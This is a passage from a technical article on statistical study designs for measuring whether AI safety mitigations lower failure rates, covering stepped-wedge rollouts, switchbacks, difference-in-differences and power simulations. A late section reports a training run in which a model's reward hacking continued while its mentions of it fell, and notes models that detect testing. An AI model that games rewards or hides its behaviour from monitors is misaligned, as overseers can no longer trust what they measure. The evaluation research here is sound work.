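| A | 0 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 2 (0.75%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| B | 0 (1%) | 0 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 2 (0.75%) |
| C | 0 (1%) | 0 (1%) | 0 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

This mitigation never increases failures, but an analysis that assumes an immediate, constant effect can wrongly estimate that it does. Between periods 3 and 4, the failure rate falls by 0.25 percentage points in groups A and B, which already had the mitigation. A constant effect can't explain that fall, so the analysis attributes it to a general improvement over time. Group C receives the mitigation in period 4 and its rate stays at 1%, so it appears to have got worse relative to the supposed general improvement.

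Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, give a general formula for the estimate that such an analysis produces on average. With three groups and four periods, it becomes

[(3 + 9γ) × δ₁ + δ₂ − 3γ × δ₃] / (4 + 6γ)

Here δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the true reductions in the first, second and third periods of exposure, and γ is the correlation between one deployment's observed failure rates in two different periods. The third-period reduction has a negative weight, so a larger reduction in that period lowers the estimate. With γ = 0.5, the average estimate for the table is an increase of 0.07 points, although the true reduction averages 0.25 points over the three exposure periods.

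Collecting more runs makes this bias worse. If baselines had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, γ would be 0.5 with about 400 runs per deployment in each period. With 4,000 runs, γ rises to about 0.91 and the apparent increase grows to 0.12 points. If the estimate ignores the correlation, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero, it has the right sign but is only a quarter of the true average reduction.

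Effects can also vary with calendar time, for example if attackers everywhere learn to evade a filter in the same week. Lee and colleagues find that the constant-effect analysis is fairly reliable when this happens. With three groups, it correctly estimates the average effect over periods 2 and 3. An analysis that instead lets the effect vary with exposure time can be badly wrong, and in larger designs can give the wrong sign. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance, from knowledge of the mitigation, whether its effect is likely to vary with calendar time or exposure time.

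### Three models of the effect

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, compare several statistical models. Let Yᵢⱼₖ be 1 if run k of deployment i in period j fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let Xᵢⱼ be 1 if the deployment has the mitigation and 0 if not, and let sᵢⱼ be its exposure time. I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With minus signs added so that each δ is a reduction, three of the models are

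immediate treatment: Yᵢⱼₖ = βⱼ − δXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + ξᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

exposure-time indicator: Yᵢⱼₖ = βⱼ − [sum over s of δₛ × I(sᵢⱼ = s)] + αᵢ + ξᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

delayed constant: Yᵢⱼₖ = βⱼ − [sum over s from 1 to w of δₛ × I(sᵢⱼ = s)] − δ × I(sᵢⱼ > w) + αᵢ + ξᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

In all three, βⱼ is the average failure rate in period j without the mitigation, αᵢ is a lasting difference between deployment i and the average, ξᵢⱼ is a temporary shift in that deployment during that period, and εᵢⱼₖ is the remaining randomness of a single run.

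The immediate-treatment model has one δ for all exposure times. The exposure-time-indicator model has a separate δₛ for each period of exposure, with no constraint on how they are related. The evaluator can report the average of the δₛ or the reduction at one chosen exposure time. In the delayed-constant model, the effect can vary in any way during the first w periods and is constant after that. This model suits a mitigation with a known ramp-up, such as a filter whose threshold the team will adjust for a month, provided the evaluator chooses w before seeing the results.

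The more flexible models have larger standard errors. In the three-group table, δ₃ appears in only one cell, group A in period 4, when every group has the mitigation. To estimate it, the analyst must work out what the failure rate in period 4 would have been without the mitigation. That calculation uses group C's failure rate and an estimate of δ₁ from earlier periods, and both add error.

For this layout, the variance of the average reduction is 1.3 times as large with the exposure-time-indicator model as with the immediate-treatment model if all deployments have the same baseline, and about 2.5 times as large if baselines differ greatly. When baselines differ greatly, the delayed-constant model with w = 1 estimates the later effect with about 30% less variance than averaging δ₂ and δ₃ from the exposure-time-indicator model.

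### How much larger the study must be

Kenny and colleagues calculated the sample sizes that a range of medical designs would need for 90% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Switching from the immediate-treatment model to the exposure-time-indicator model commonly multiplied the required sample by 1.5 to 3, and often by much more. These multipliers apply when the effect really is immediate and constant, so the extra sample serves only to protect against that assumption being wrong. In some designs, adding individuals to each cluster could not achieve the target power, and more clusters were needed.

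The loss of power depends heavily on the exposure times of interest. The next table gives the paper's approximate results for a design with eight groups. A cluster-period is one cluster, such as a clinic, in one period.

| Effect to be estimated | Individuals per cluster-period |
|---|---|
| In exposure period 1 | 6 |
| Average over exposure periods 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Average over exposure periods 1 to 8 | 10 |
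| Average over exposure periods 4 to 8 | 20 |
| In exposure period 6 | 36 |

All eight groups reach the first exposure period, but only three reach the sixth. Kenny and colleagues therefore suggest considering a parallel design when the long-term effect matters most, since it keeps its control group until the end.

Extra periods before the rollout increase power more than extra periods after it. In a six-group design with 70% power, when clusters had moderate and stable differences, one more baseline period increased power by about 8% and three more increased it by about 18%, while extra periods at the end added little. Additional baseline data give a more precise estimate of how each cluster differs from the others, so the gain disappears if clusters don't differ. Doubling the sample in the existing baseline period had the same effect as adding a period. AI developers can benefit from this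 because they may already have logs from months before the rollout and would only need to judge them.

An evaluator could reduce the amount of judging by scoring only the runs shortly before and after each group's switch. Statisticians call this a staircase design. But if the study covers only one period after each switch, it can estimate only δ₁ and would miss the benefit of a mitigation that takes effect late.

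*Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs* (Hughes, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for a planned trial of support for patients with high blood pressure. The trial has 25 health facilities in five groups, about 20 patients per facility and 14 periods of three months. The planners expected 40% of patients to have their blood pressure under control without the support, and hoped to raise this to 60%.

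| Effect to be estimated | Effect free to vary with exposure time | Effect constant within three blocks of time |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure periods 3 and 4 | 82% power | 94% |
| Exposure periods 5 to 10 | 39% | 75% |

An immediate-treatment model would have had 99.9% power. The later effect is harder to detect even though it covers more periods, because fewer facilities reach those exposure times and none remain without the support for comparison. Hughes and colleagues consider the compromise of assuming a constant effect within blocks riskier for the six later periods than for the two middle ones. Measuring patients at every facility from the beginning of the study would also have increased power, from 82% to 92%.

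### From medical trials to rare AI failures

These figures come from medical designs, and several of their assumptions don't hold for rare AI failures. Kenny and colleagues studied continuous outcomes with linear models, in which noise doesn't depend on the effect. Power then depends only on the size of the average effect being estimated, not on how the effect changes over time. For a yes-or-no outcome, the noise falls with the failure rate. Hughes and colleagues show that power in a logistic model depends on the effect in each exposure period, so the evaluator has to specify the expected effect for every period.

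The effect in the running example, a drop from 1% to 0.5%, is also much smaller, at about 0.06 standard deviations of a single run. Detecting it would take about 12 times as many clusters as detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, with the same correlations and number of runs per cell. The figures of 6 and 36 individuals are therefore useful only as a comparison. At a 1% failure rate, a cell of 36 runs has a 70% chance of containing no failures, and estimates from such sparse cells are unreliable.

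But AI deployments can supply thousands of runs per period, far more than the number of patients in most clinics. With cells that large, power depends mainly on the number of deployments and the size of their temporary shifts, ξᵢⱼ. A customer could cause such a shift by launching a new product or attracting a group of attackers. AI developers can estimate the size of these shifts from past logs, but not from medical trials.

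### When each group should switch

*Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many units should have the treatment in each period when a mitigation has to stay on once it starts. The paper starts with two simple cases. If failure rates change over time but units are alike, the best design is parallel, with half the units treated throughout. If units differ but their failure rates don't change over time, every unit should switch to the treatment halfway through.

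When both kinds of difference exist, the best treated share rises steadily. In period t of T it is

(2t − 1) / (2T)

With four periods, the share of deployments that have the mitigation is 1/8 in the first period, then 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. One eighth therefore start with the mitigation, and one eighth never receive it during the study. This plan needs about 11% fewer deployments than the one in the three-group table if the deployments' baselines differ greatly and the effect is immediate and constant.

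The plan changes if the effect takes several periods to build up. Xiong and colleagues call this carryover, meaning that treatment in one period also affects outcomes in later ones. The rollout should then begin more slowly and end with a larger treated share, because the later effects can be measured only in units treated for long enough. With one period of carryover, the best treated shares over four periods are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, as in the three-group table. With two periods of carryover in a ten-period study, about 7% of units should be treated in the second period, compared with 15% without carryover.

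These results assume that the mitigation's effect builds up over a known period and then stays constant, and that the goal is to estimate the effect of each period of exposure precisely. A developer who wants to know only the final effect, or who doubts that the effect will last, may do better to leave some deployments without the mitigation until the end.

### Switching a mitigation on and off

In a switchback, carryover means that a mitigation continues to affect failures after the evaluator turns it off, or takes time to work after the evaluator turns it on. Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts at most m periods. Their estimate uses a period's outcome only if the assignment was the same in that period and the m periods before it. Frequent switching leaves few usable outcomes, while infrequent switching gives few independent comparisons.

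"Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments" derives the schedule that minimises the worst-case variance. If the mitigation's effects carry over for m periods, the evaluator tosses a fair coin at the start, again after 2m periods, and then every m periods, leaving a final block of 2m periods. In a 12-period study with m = 2, the tosses come at periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. If the coin lands heads, the mitigation is on until the next toss, and if it lands tails, the mitigation is off. Two heads in a row therefore leave it on.

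The evaluator can test whether the mitigation has any effect by using a permutation test that draws other schedules by the same rule. This test doesn't require a model of how failures vary over time, but a single deployment may allow too few schedules for a significant result. Four tosses produce 16 schedules, and each has a mirror image whose estimate is equally large in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six tosses, which take 8m periods. If the carryover lasts three weeks, that is 24 weeks, and a 12-week study would have only two tosses.

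Using more deployments solves this problem. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* covers designs that randomise each unit's schedule separately. This creates many more possible combinations of schedules. It also means that some deployments will have the mitigation while others don't at the same time, which helps to cancel out changes that affect all of them.

Regular alternation is simpler than coin tosses but riskier, because it can line up with daily cycles. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that switches every hour. A day has an even number of hours, so the morning rush always falls in the same arm. A filter that alternated every 12 hours could be on during every working day and off every night.

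Hu makes the length of each stretch random instead of tossing a coin at fixed times. The chance of switching is low until the carryover from the previous stretch has passed, and much higher afterwards. In long studies, this lowers the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% compared with tossing a coin for each block of equal length. The guarantee covers the least favourable pattern of outcomes, so the gain on ordinary traffic could be smaller or larger.

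### Which mitigations can be turned off

Filters, system prompts and monitoring tools suit a switchback best, because an operator can turn them on or off for each request. A retrained model can also alternate with its predecessor if the developer keeps both running. But conversations that began under one version may continue under the other, and an agent's saved notes or stored responses can carry the previous version's behaviour into the next period. The evaluator can limit this by keeping each conversation on one version and clearing stored responses at every switch.

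Mitigations that work by changing people are poor candidates for a switchback. Xiong and colleagues note that hospital staff keep the skills they learned in a training programme after it stops. The falling share of red alerts at Penda suggests that clinicians learned from the tool too, so turning it off would not have restored their old error rate. If half of a mitigation's effect persisted whenever it was off, a switchback in the running example would compare failure rates of 0.75% and 0.5%. The measured reduction would be half the true one, and detecting it would take about 15,600 runs per arm instead of 4,670.

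Some mitigations should stay on for safety reasons, even if they are easy to turn off. For example, repeatedly removing a filter exposes users to avoidable harm if there is good evidence that it works and the failures it prevents are severe. A stepped-wedge rollout is better in this case if the developer can't launch the filter everywhere at once, because randomising the launch order adds no further delay.

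## Before-and-after evidence from deployed systems

Developers often launch a mitigation for every user at once, or let customers decide when to switch. Without randomisation, an evaluator has to infer the effect from failure rates before and after the launch. An interrupted time series tracks one system's failure rate across the launch date. Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that did not receive the mitigation over the same period. Both designs usually need more data than a randomised test, but the greater danger is that something other than the mitigation also changed.

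### Interrupted time series

The evaluator measures the failure rate at regular intervals, such as weekly, and fits one line before the launch and another after it:

failure rate in week t = β₀ + β₁ × t + D × [β₂ + β₃ × (t − t₀)] + error

D is 0 before the launch week t₀ and 1 from then on. β₀ and β₁ describe the level and trend before the launch, β₂ is the jump at the launch, and β₃ is the change in trend. A mitigation that works immediately makes β₂ negative, while one that takes effect gradually makes β₃ negative.

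Including the trend terms makes the estimate of the jump, β₂, less precise, because the evaluator has to extend both lines to the launch date and a fitted line is least certain at its ends. With equal periods before and after the launch and independent weeks, the estimate has about four times the variance of a simple difference between the two averages. In the running example, this raises the requirement from 4,670 runs on each side of the launch to about 18,700.

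Leaving the trend out requires less data, but it can make an existing decline look like an effect of the mitigation. If the failure rate was already falling by 0.02 points a week, the average for the 26 weeks after the launch would be about half a point lower than for the 26 weeks before it, even if the mitigation did nothing.

Successive weeks also tend to resemble each other, because a new attack or a popular new use of the system can last for several weeks. Let φ be the correlation between one week's failure rate and the next, and suppose it fades to φ² after two weeks, φ³ after three and so on. If σ² is the variance of a weekly rate, the average over a long series of T weeks has variance

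(σ²/T) × (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …) = (σ²/T) × (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

When φ is 0.5, the last factor is 3, so a year of weekly data contains about as much information as 17 independent weeks. When φ is 0.8, it contains about as much as six independent weeks. An analyst who ignored a correlation of 0.5 would find a significant change in about 26% of long series in which nothing had changed.

Judging more runs each week does not reduce the week-to-week variation in the true failure rate, just as repeating one prompt does not reduce the variation between prompts. Suppose the true weekly rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points and a correlation of φ = 0.5 between consecutive weeks. With 12 weeks on either side of the launch, the power to detect a half-point reduction can't exceed about 73%, however many runs the evaluator judges. Allowing for trends lowers that limit to roughly a third.

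Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated series of 10 to 100 periods with correlations from −0.9 to 0.9. Effects had to be larger to be detected when the series was shorter, the correlation was higher or the launch was away from the midpoint. Changes in level were generally easier to detect than changes in trend. Few published studies calculate power. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* notes that the field has no widely accepted standard for sample size and most studies don't discuss power.

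*Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* provides programs for two models that suit small weekly counts of failures, the Poisson and the negative binomial, which allows counts to vary more than the Poisson does. Power depended on sample size differently under the two models, so an evaluator should check past logs for extra variation before choosing one.

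### Adding a comparison group

Suppose the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% among customers who received the mitigation and from 0.9% to 0.7% among customers who did not. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimated reduction of 0.3 percentage points. This removes lasting differences between the groups and any change that affects both equally. The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that the two groups' average failure rates would have changed by the same amount without the mitigation.

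The estimate now contains random error from four averages instead of two. If the comparison group stays at 1%, detecting the reduction in the running example takes about 10,900 runs in each group in each period, or 43,600 in all. Difference-in-differences is still often a better choice than a time series with fitted trends. Schochet (2021), in *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences*, found that it has considerably more power than standard interrupted time series, including versions that add a comparison group but fit trends to both groups. The required samples were larger when groups adopted a treatment at different times.

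Whether two groups have parallel trends depends on the scale used to measure failures. Suppose a mitigation has no effect, and a new attack doubles failure rates from 1% to 2% in the mitigated group and from 0.5% to 1% in the comparison group. Measured in percentage points, the mitigation appears to increase failures by half a point. On a logarithmic scale, which compares relative changes, its estimated effect is zero. The logarithmic scale is the better choice when an evaluator expects outside events to multiply failure rates.

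Evaluators usually check whether the groups' failure rates moved together before the launch. With 10,900 runs in each group and period, a check on two earlier periods would miss a divergence of half a percentage point about a quarter of the time. That divergence is as large as the effect under study, so a non-significant result is weak support for the assumption that the rates would have kept moving together without the launch.

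### When the traffic changes

The two-group example shows how a failure rate can nearly halve with no mitigation. High-risk prompts fail in 9.1% of runs and low-risk prompts in 0.1%. If the high-risk share of traffic falls from 10% to 5%, the overall failure rate becomes

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 9.1% = 0.55%

The system behaves exactly as before on every prompt, so the 45% reduction has nothing to do with the mitigation, and more runs would only make the evaluator more confident in it. The shift in the mix would also make a real effect look too large. If the mitigation halved both groups' failure rates during the same shift, the overall rate would fall to 0.275%, an apparent reduction of 72.5% instead of 50%.

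Calculating each group's failure rate separately and weighting both periods by the same mix corrects for the change in mix. With the original weights, the later rate in the first case is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%, so the false reduction disappears.

Reweighting reduces precision because the later period contains few high-risk runs, and each gets double weight. If the mitigation did nothing, the variance of the later rate would be about 1.9 times as large as with an unchanged mix. If the mitigation halved both rates, the study would need about 5,740 runs in each period, compared with 4,380 for a stratified test with a stable mix. An evaluator who can choose which logged runs to judge avoids this loss of precision by judging extra high-risk ones.

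The correction handles only differences the evaluator can see. Determined attackers may leave while curious users keep sending similar prompts, which would change the mix of users within the high-risk group. The evaluator should also sort runs by prompt rather than response, because the mitigation changes the responses, and apply the same sorting rule to both periods.

Sometimes the mitigation itself changes the traffic. If a strict filter makes attackers give up, the share of high-risk traffic falls. That drop is part of the filter's benefit, but reweighting to the old traffic mix removes it from the estimate. Developers should report both the reweighted rate, which estimates how the new system would handle the old traffic, and the raw rate, which describes what users now experience.

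### Updates, graders and spikes

If a developer updates the model in the same week that it launches a filter, a time series measures only their combined effect. If the developer still has the old version, an evaluator can run a paired test on real traffic by replaying logged prompts from both periods through the system with and without the filter. Replay works well for single requests but less well for long conversations, because users' later messages depended on the original responses.

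Changing the grader between periods can create a false reduction, as can judge errors that differ between versions. The evaluator should store the old outputs, because scores alone can't be regraded, and then judge both periods again with one grader and one set of rules.

Teams often launch mitigations just after failures have spiked, which can make a useless mitigation look effective. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate of 1% and 2,000 judged runs a week. The worst of 12 weeks will have a rate of about 1.4% by chance alone. If the team launches a useless mitigation after that week, the expected rate in the next week is still 1%, an apparent reduction of more than a quarter.

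The evaluator can reduce this bias by using a baseline that excludes the weeks that prompted the launch. A comparison group doesn't help if the developer gave the mitigation to the customers with the worst recent week, because the other customers had no spike to recover from.

### Deployments that adopt at different times

When customers adopt a mitigation on different dates, many analysts use two-way fixed effects. This regression has a constant for each deployment, a constant for each period and a single effect for the mitigation. Like the immediate-treatment model for stepped-wedge studies, it can estimate the effect wrongly if the effect grows over time, because it compares later adopters with earlier ones whose failure rates are still falling.

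Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid these comparisons in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They place deployments that adopt in the same period g into one cohort, then estimate a separate effect for each cohort in each later period t:

effect(g, t) = (cohort's change from period g − 1 to t) − (comparison group's change from period g − 1 to t)

The comparison group is either the deployments that never adopt the mitigation or those that have not yet adopted it by period t. In the table below, the mitigation lowers the failure rate by 0.25 points in its first month and 0.5 points in its second, while outside events raise and then lower every group's rate.

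| Cohort | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts in March | 1.20% | 1.05% | 0.75% |
| Adopts in April | 1.00% | 1.10% | 0.80% |
| Never adopts | 0.80% | 0.90% | 0.85% |

The estimate for the March adopters is (1.05 − 1.20) − (0.90 − 0.80) = −0.25 points in March and (0.75 − 1.20) − (0.85 − 0.80) = −0.50 points in April. The estimate for the April adopters is (0.80 − 1.10) − (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.25 points. All three match the true effects. With cohorts of equal size, the average estimate is a reduction of 0.33 points. Two-way fixed effects would give a reduction of 0.25 points, because in this layout the regression puts no weight on the March adopters' larger reduction in April.

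The evaluator can average the separate effects over all cohorts and periods, or average them by time since adoption to see whether a mitigation takes effect late. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a review of such methods, emphasises that these averages remain meaningful however much the effects vary. The method still assumes parallel trends, either across all deployments or among those with similar recorded characteristics. Customers who adopt a safety filter early may be those who expect more attacks, and changing the estimator does not correct for that.

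Small cohorts make the estimates noisy. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Many of its cohorts contained fewer than 100 projects, so the paper notes that estimating effects cohort by cohort may be less precise than fitting one model to the pooled data.

### A simulation of 5,000 software teams

Researchers can rarely tell from real data which estimator is right, because they can't observe what would have happened without the change. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, avoided this problem by simulating 5,000 software teams. About 30% never adopted AI tools, and the rest adopted them in week 16, 24 or 32 of a year. Alenezi also simulated each adopting team without the tools, using the same random numbers, so the true effect was known.

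Adoption raised the share of software releases that failed by 4.14 percentage points on average. A mitigation should lower failures instead, but the statistical problem is much the same.

| Method | Estimated increase (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 | |
| Before and after, adopters only | 4.53 | 4.40 to 4.67 |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 | 3.65 to 3.95 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 | 4.07 to 4.63 |

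The simple comparison gave an estimate that was too high because defects were rising in all teams, and two-way fixed effects gave one that was too low because the effect grew after adoption. Neither interval includes the true effect. The interval from Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator does, but it is about twice as wide.

With about 48 teams, the method had power of 0.89 to detect the average effect. Its power to detect whether the effect depended on a team's engineering capability was only 0.61 with 192 teams and reached 0.91 with 384.

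Most of this gap has two causes. The true effects were 5.6 points in less capable teams and 2.8 points in more capable ones, and the difference of 2.8 points is smaller than the average effect of 4.14. An estimate of the difference between two halves of a sample also has four times the variance of an estimate of the overall average. The required number of teams therefore grows by a factor of about 4 × (4.14/2.8)² = 8.7, from 48 to about 420.

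These numbers assume that adoption dates are exact, failures are recorded without error and 30% of teams serve as permanent controls. If the noise stayed the same, detecting a half-point effect would require nearly 70 times as many teams. A system with a 1% failure rate and thousands of runs per customer would have much less noise, so evaluators should repeat the calculation with their own data instead of relying on the figure of 48.

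The simulation also shows that a failure rate can fall mostly because its denominator grows. When less capable teams used AI agents to automate testing and releases, the share of releases that failed dropped from 23.5% to 16.7%, a reduction of 29%. The number of failed releases per week fell by only 5%, from 0.85 to 0.81, because most of the drop in the share came from making smaller and more frequent releases. In the most capable teams, the share barely changed while weekly failures rose from 0.31 to 0.41. Similarly, an AI agent's failure rate per step could fall mostly because its developer split each job into more steps.

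### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

Published results from live systems seldom contain enough information to check for these problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), one of the more detailed examples, estimates that a model update and related changes led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's rules in recent production traffic. The post covers three areas and combines the production figures with two other kinds of test. The reductions in the middle column below come from the published compliance scores.

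| Area | Production traffic | Automated test (failure rate before and after) | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% (73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% (50% to 3%) | 42% |

The columns use different baselines. OpenAI compared the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025 for production traffic and with the previous GPT-5 model for the automated scores, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The automated tests also used conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures. If the August model's own failures guided that selection, some of the improvement is regression to the mean, as it would be for any list of past failures.

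The post gives no absolute failure rate for the production figures, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 14% or from 1% to 0.35%. Readers also cannot calculate how many bad responses were prevented. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the 65% figure refers to "challenging conversations" about mental health, and OpenAI did not publish how many of those there were.

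The production figures also lack sample sizes and confidence intervals, though chance is probably a minor concern. If the baseline were 10%, about 230 relevant conversations in each period would be enough to detect a 65% reduction, and ChatGPT has enough traffic to supply them. Identifying those conversations is harder. OpenAI said its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. If false positives never led to a bad response, and their share of flagged conversations rose from a half to two thirds, the measured failure rate would fall by a third with no improvement in the model.

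The clinicians' smaller reductions could be consistent with the other columns, because labelling errors can make a reduction look smaller. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of ratings. If each independently mislabelled 15% of responses, they would agree about 75% of the time, and a true drop from 50% to 10% would be measured as a drop from 50% to 22%. But some of the disagreement probably reflects differences of professional opinion rather than mistakes.

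The biggest difficulty is attributing the reduction to a particular change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the model update to 3 October. But in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI had already announced plans to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models and to add parental controls within a month. Testing of the routing system had begun by 28 September, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT quoted in Willison (2025). OpenAI credits the reduction in the self-harm category to additional safeguards as well as the new model. If the traffic and grading stayed comparable, the comparison therefore supports a claim about the combined effect of these changes, but it can't separate the effect of retraining from that of routing.

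OpenAI also cautioned that later measurements may not be comparable with these, because its definitions and tools will change. Regrading a stored sample from August with each new grader would keep the series usable.

### Fewer visible failures, more real ones

A mitigation can also hide failures from the measurement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example of this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The example comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

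According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, yet even a perfect count of the hacks the model mentioned would have shown a fall of about 10%, from 89 to 80.

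Google also examined a comparable run without the pressure on the model's reasoning, and mentions stayed roughly constant there. This run serves as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences design and supports the conclusion that the pressure caused the decline in mentions. It could not show that the decline was misleading, so Google needed a second measure, based on the solutions themselves, that the model could not improve just by writing less about what it was doing.

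### Obstacles to monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, describes the problems that practitioners face in live systems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It does not measure how often these problems occur.

Several of those obstacles affect the designs described here. Developers struggle to keep logs across distributed infrastructure, and an evaluator without complete logs may not know when a deployment switched or how its traffic changed. Drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or inputs, can be mistaken for the effect of a mitigation. Because people and AI systems influence each other, a mitigation can also alter the prompts used to judge it. The report also lists deceptive behaviour as hard to identify and notes that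 some models have detected when they were being tested, which is a reason to measure failures in real use despite these difficulties.

How often to measure is still an open question, according to NIST (2026). Measuring more often can add little to an estimate of an average effect, because failure rates on nearby days are correlated. If the correlation decays exponentially over time, a correlation of 0.5 between successive weeks corresponds to about 0.91 between successive days. With precise measurements, seven daily failure rates then contain only about 4% more information than one weekly rate. Daily monitoring is more useful for dating a change or catching a sudden failure.

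Adding deployments would provide more information than measuring more often, but a single company may not have enough deployments. Alenezi suggests that organisations pool their data. Rao and colleagues found that a lack of information sharing about data, model components and incidents is one of the main obstacles.

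## Planning a study by simulation

Each formula so far corrects for one or two complications, such as clustered runs, effects that differ between models, or a late onset. A rollout to several customers has all of them at once, and the evaluator can't just multiply the corrections together because they can overlap. A delay, for example, reduces both the average effect and the differences in effect between models. The formulas also assume that estimates are roughly normal, which is doubtful with six models or with deployments that produce only two failures a month. And they don't account for failed analyses, although software often fails to fit a statistical model to sparse data.

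Simulation avoids these problems. The evaluator generates artificial studies in which the true effect is known, runs the planned analysis on each one, and counts how often it detects the effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends this for research on natural language processing, where few comparisons fit a textbook design.

### The steps

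1. State the claim. This means fixing the models and deployments it covers, the period after launch, the smallest reduction that matters and the significance threshold. A stricter threshold needs more data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials with human participants, sets 0.005 for new causal claims. At that threshold the running example needs about 7,920 runs per arm instead of 4,670.
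2. Write an equation for the probability that a run fails.
3. Choose the baseline failure rates, the effect and the variances.
4. Generate one artificial dataset from the equation.
5. Run the planned analysis on it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times. Power is the share of datasets with a significant result in the right direction.
7. Set the average effect to zero and repeat. About 5% of results should be significant.

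For a run of prompt i from risk group r, by model j in deployment k during week t, a suitable logistic equation is

log[p / (1 − p)] = βᵣ + vᵢ + uⱼ + αₖ + λₜ + ξₖₜ + Eₖₜ × (θ + bᵢ + aⱼ + cₖ)

The terms before Eₖₜ give the failure rate without the mitigation. As in the earlier mixed model, uⱼ and vᵢ adjust the baseline for each model and prompt, while aⱼ and bᵢ adjust the mitigation's typical effect, θ. For each deployment, αₖ adjusts the baseline and cₖ adjusts the effect. The baseline βᵣ now depends on the risk group, λₜ shifts the failure rate of all deployments in week t, and ξₖₜ shifts the failure rate of deployment k in week t only.

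Eₖₜ is the share of the week during which the mitigation works in that deployment. It is 0 before onset and 1 afterwards, so it depends on exposure time. With the two risk groups used throughout, θ = −0.74 lowers the overall failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

In pseudocode:

```
for each design and each set of assumptions:
    repeat 1,000 times:
        draw v, u, α, λ, ξ, b, a, c and the onset dates
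        assign the mitigation to deployments at random
        for each run:
            compute p from the equation
            draw failure or success with probability p
        run the planned analysis
        save the estimate, the p-value and any fitting error
    power = share of repetitions with p-value ≤ 0.05
            and a lower failure rate with the mitigation
repeat everything with an average effect of zero
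```

The baseline failure rate is easy to set too high, because random differences on the log-odds scale raise the average. An upward shift adds more failures than an equal downward shift removes. If the evaluator sets βᵣ to match rates of 9.1% and 0.1%, and the other terms have a combined standard deviation of 1, the overall rate will be about 1.4% instead of 1%. The evaluator should lower βᵣ until the simulated rate matches the intended one.

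The second is the meaning of "no effect" in step 7. Setting only θ to zero keeps the differences between models, so the check exposes an analysis that treats a lucky choice of models as a general effect. If aⱼ, bᵢ and cₖ are also zero, the check will miss that mistake.

The simulation has its own random error. With S repetitions, an estimated power of P has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/S). At 80% power, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and 2.8 points with 200. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations, uses 200 repetitions for each setting. False-positive rates need more repetitions, because the difference between 5% and 6% matters. *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* (2026) uses 5,000, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 points at a 5% rate.

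### A plan with six models and twelve deployments

Suppose six models each serve two customers, which makes twelve deployments. No deployment has the mitigation in weeks 1 to 4. At the start of week 5, a coin toss for each model decides which of its two deployments receives the mitigation, and the other goes without until the study ends after week 12. The mitigation takes effect between zero and four weeks after launch, so it is working in all six treated deployments from week 9. The claim is that it halves a typical deployment's failure rate in weeks 9 to 12.

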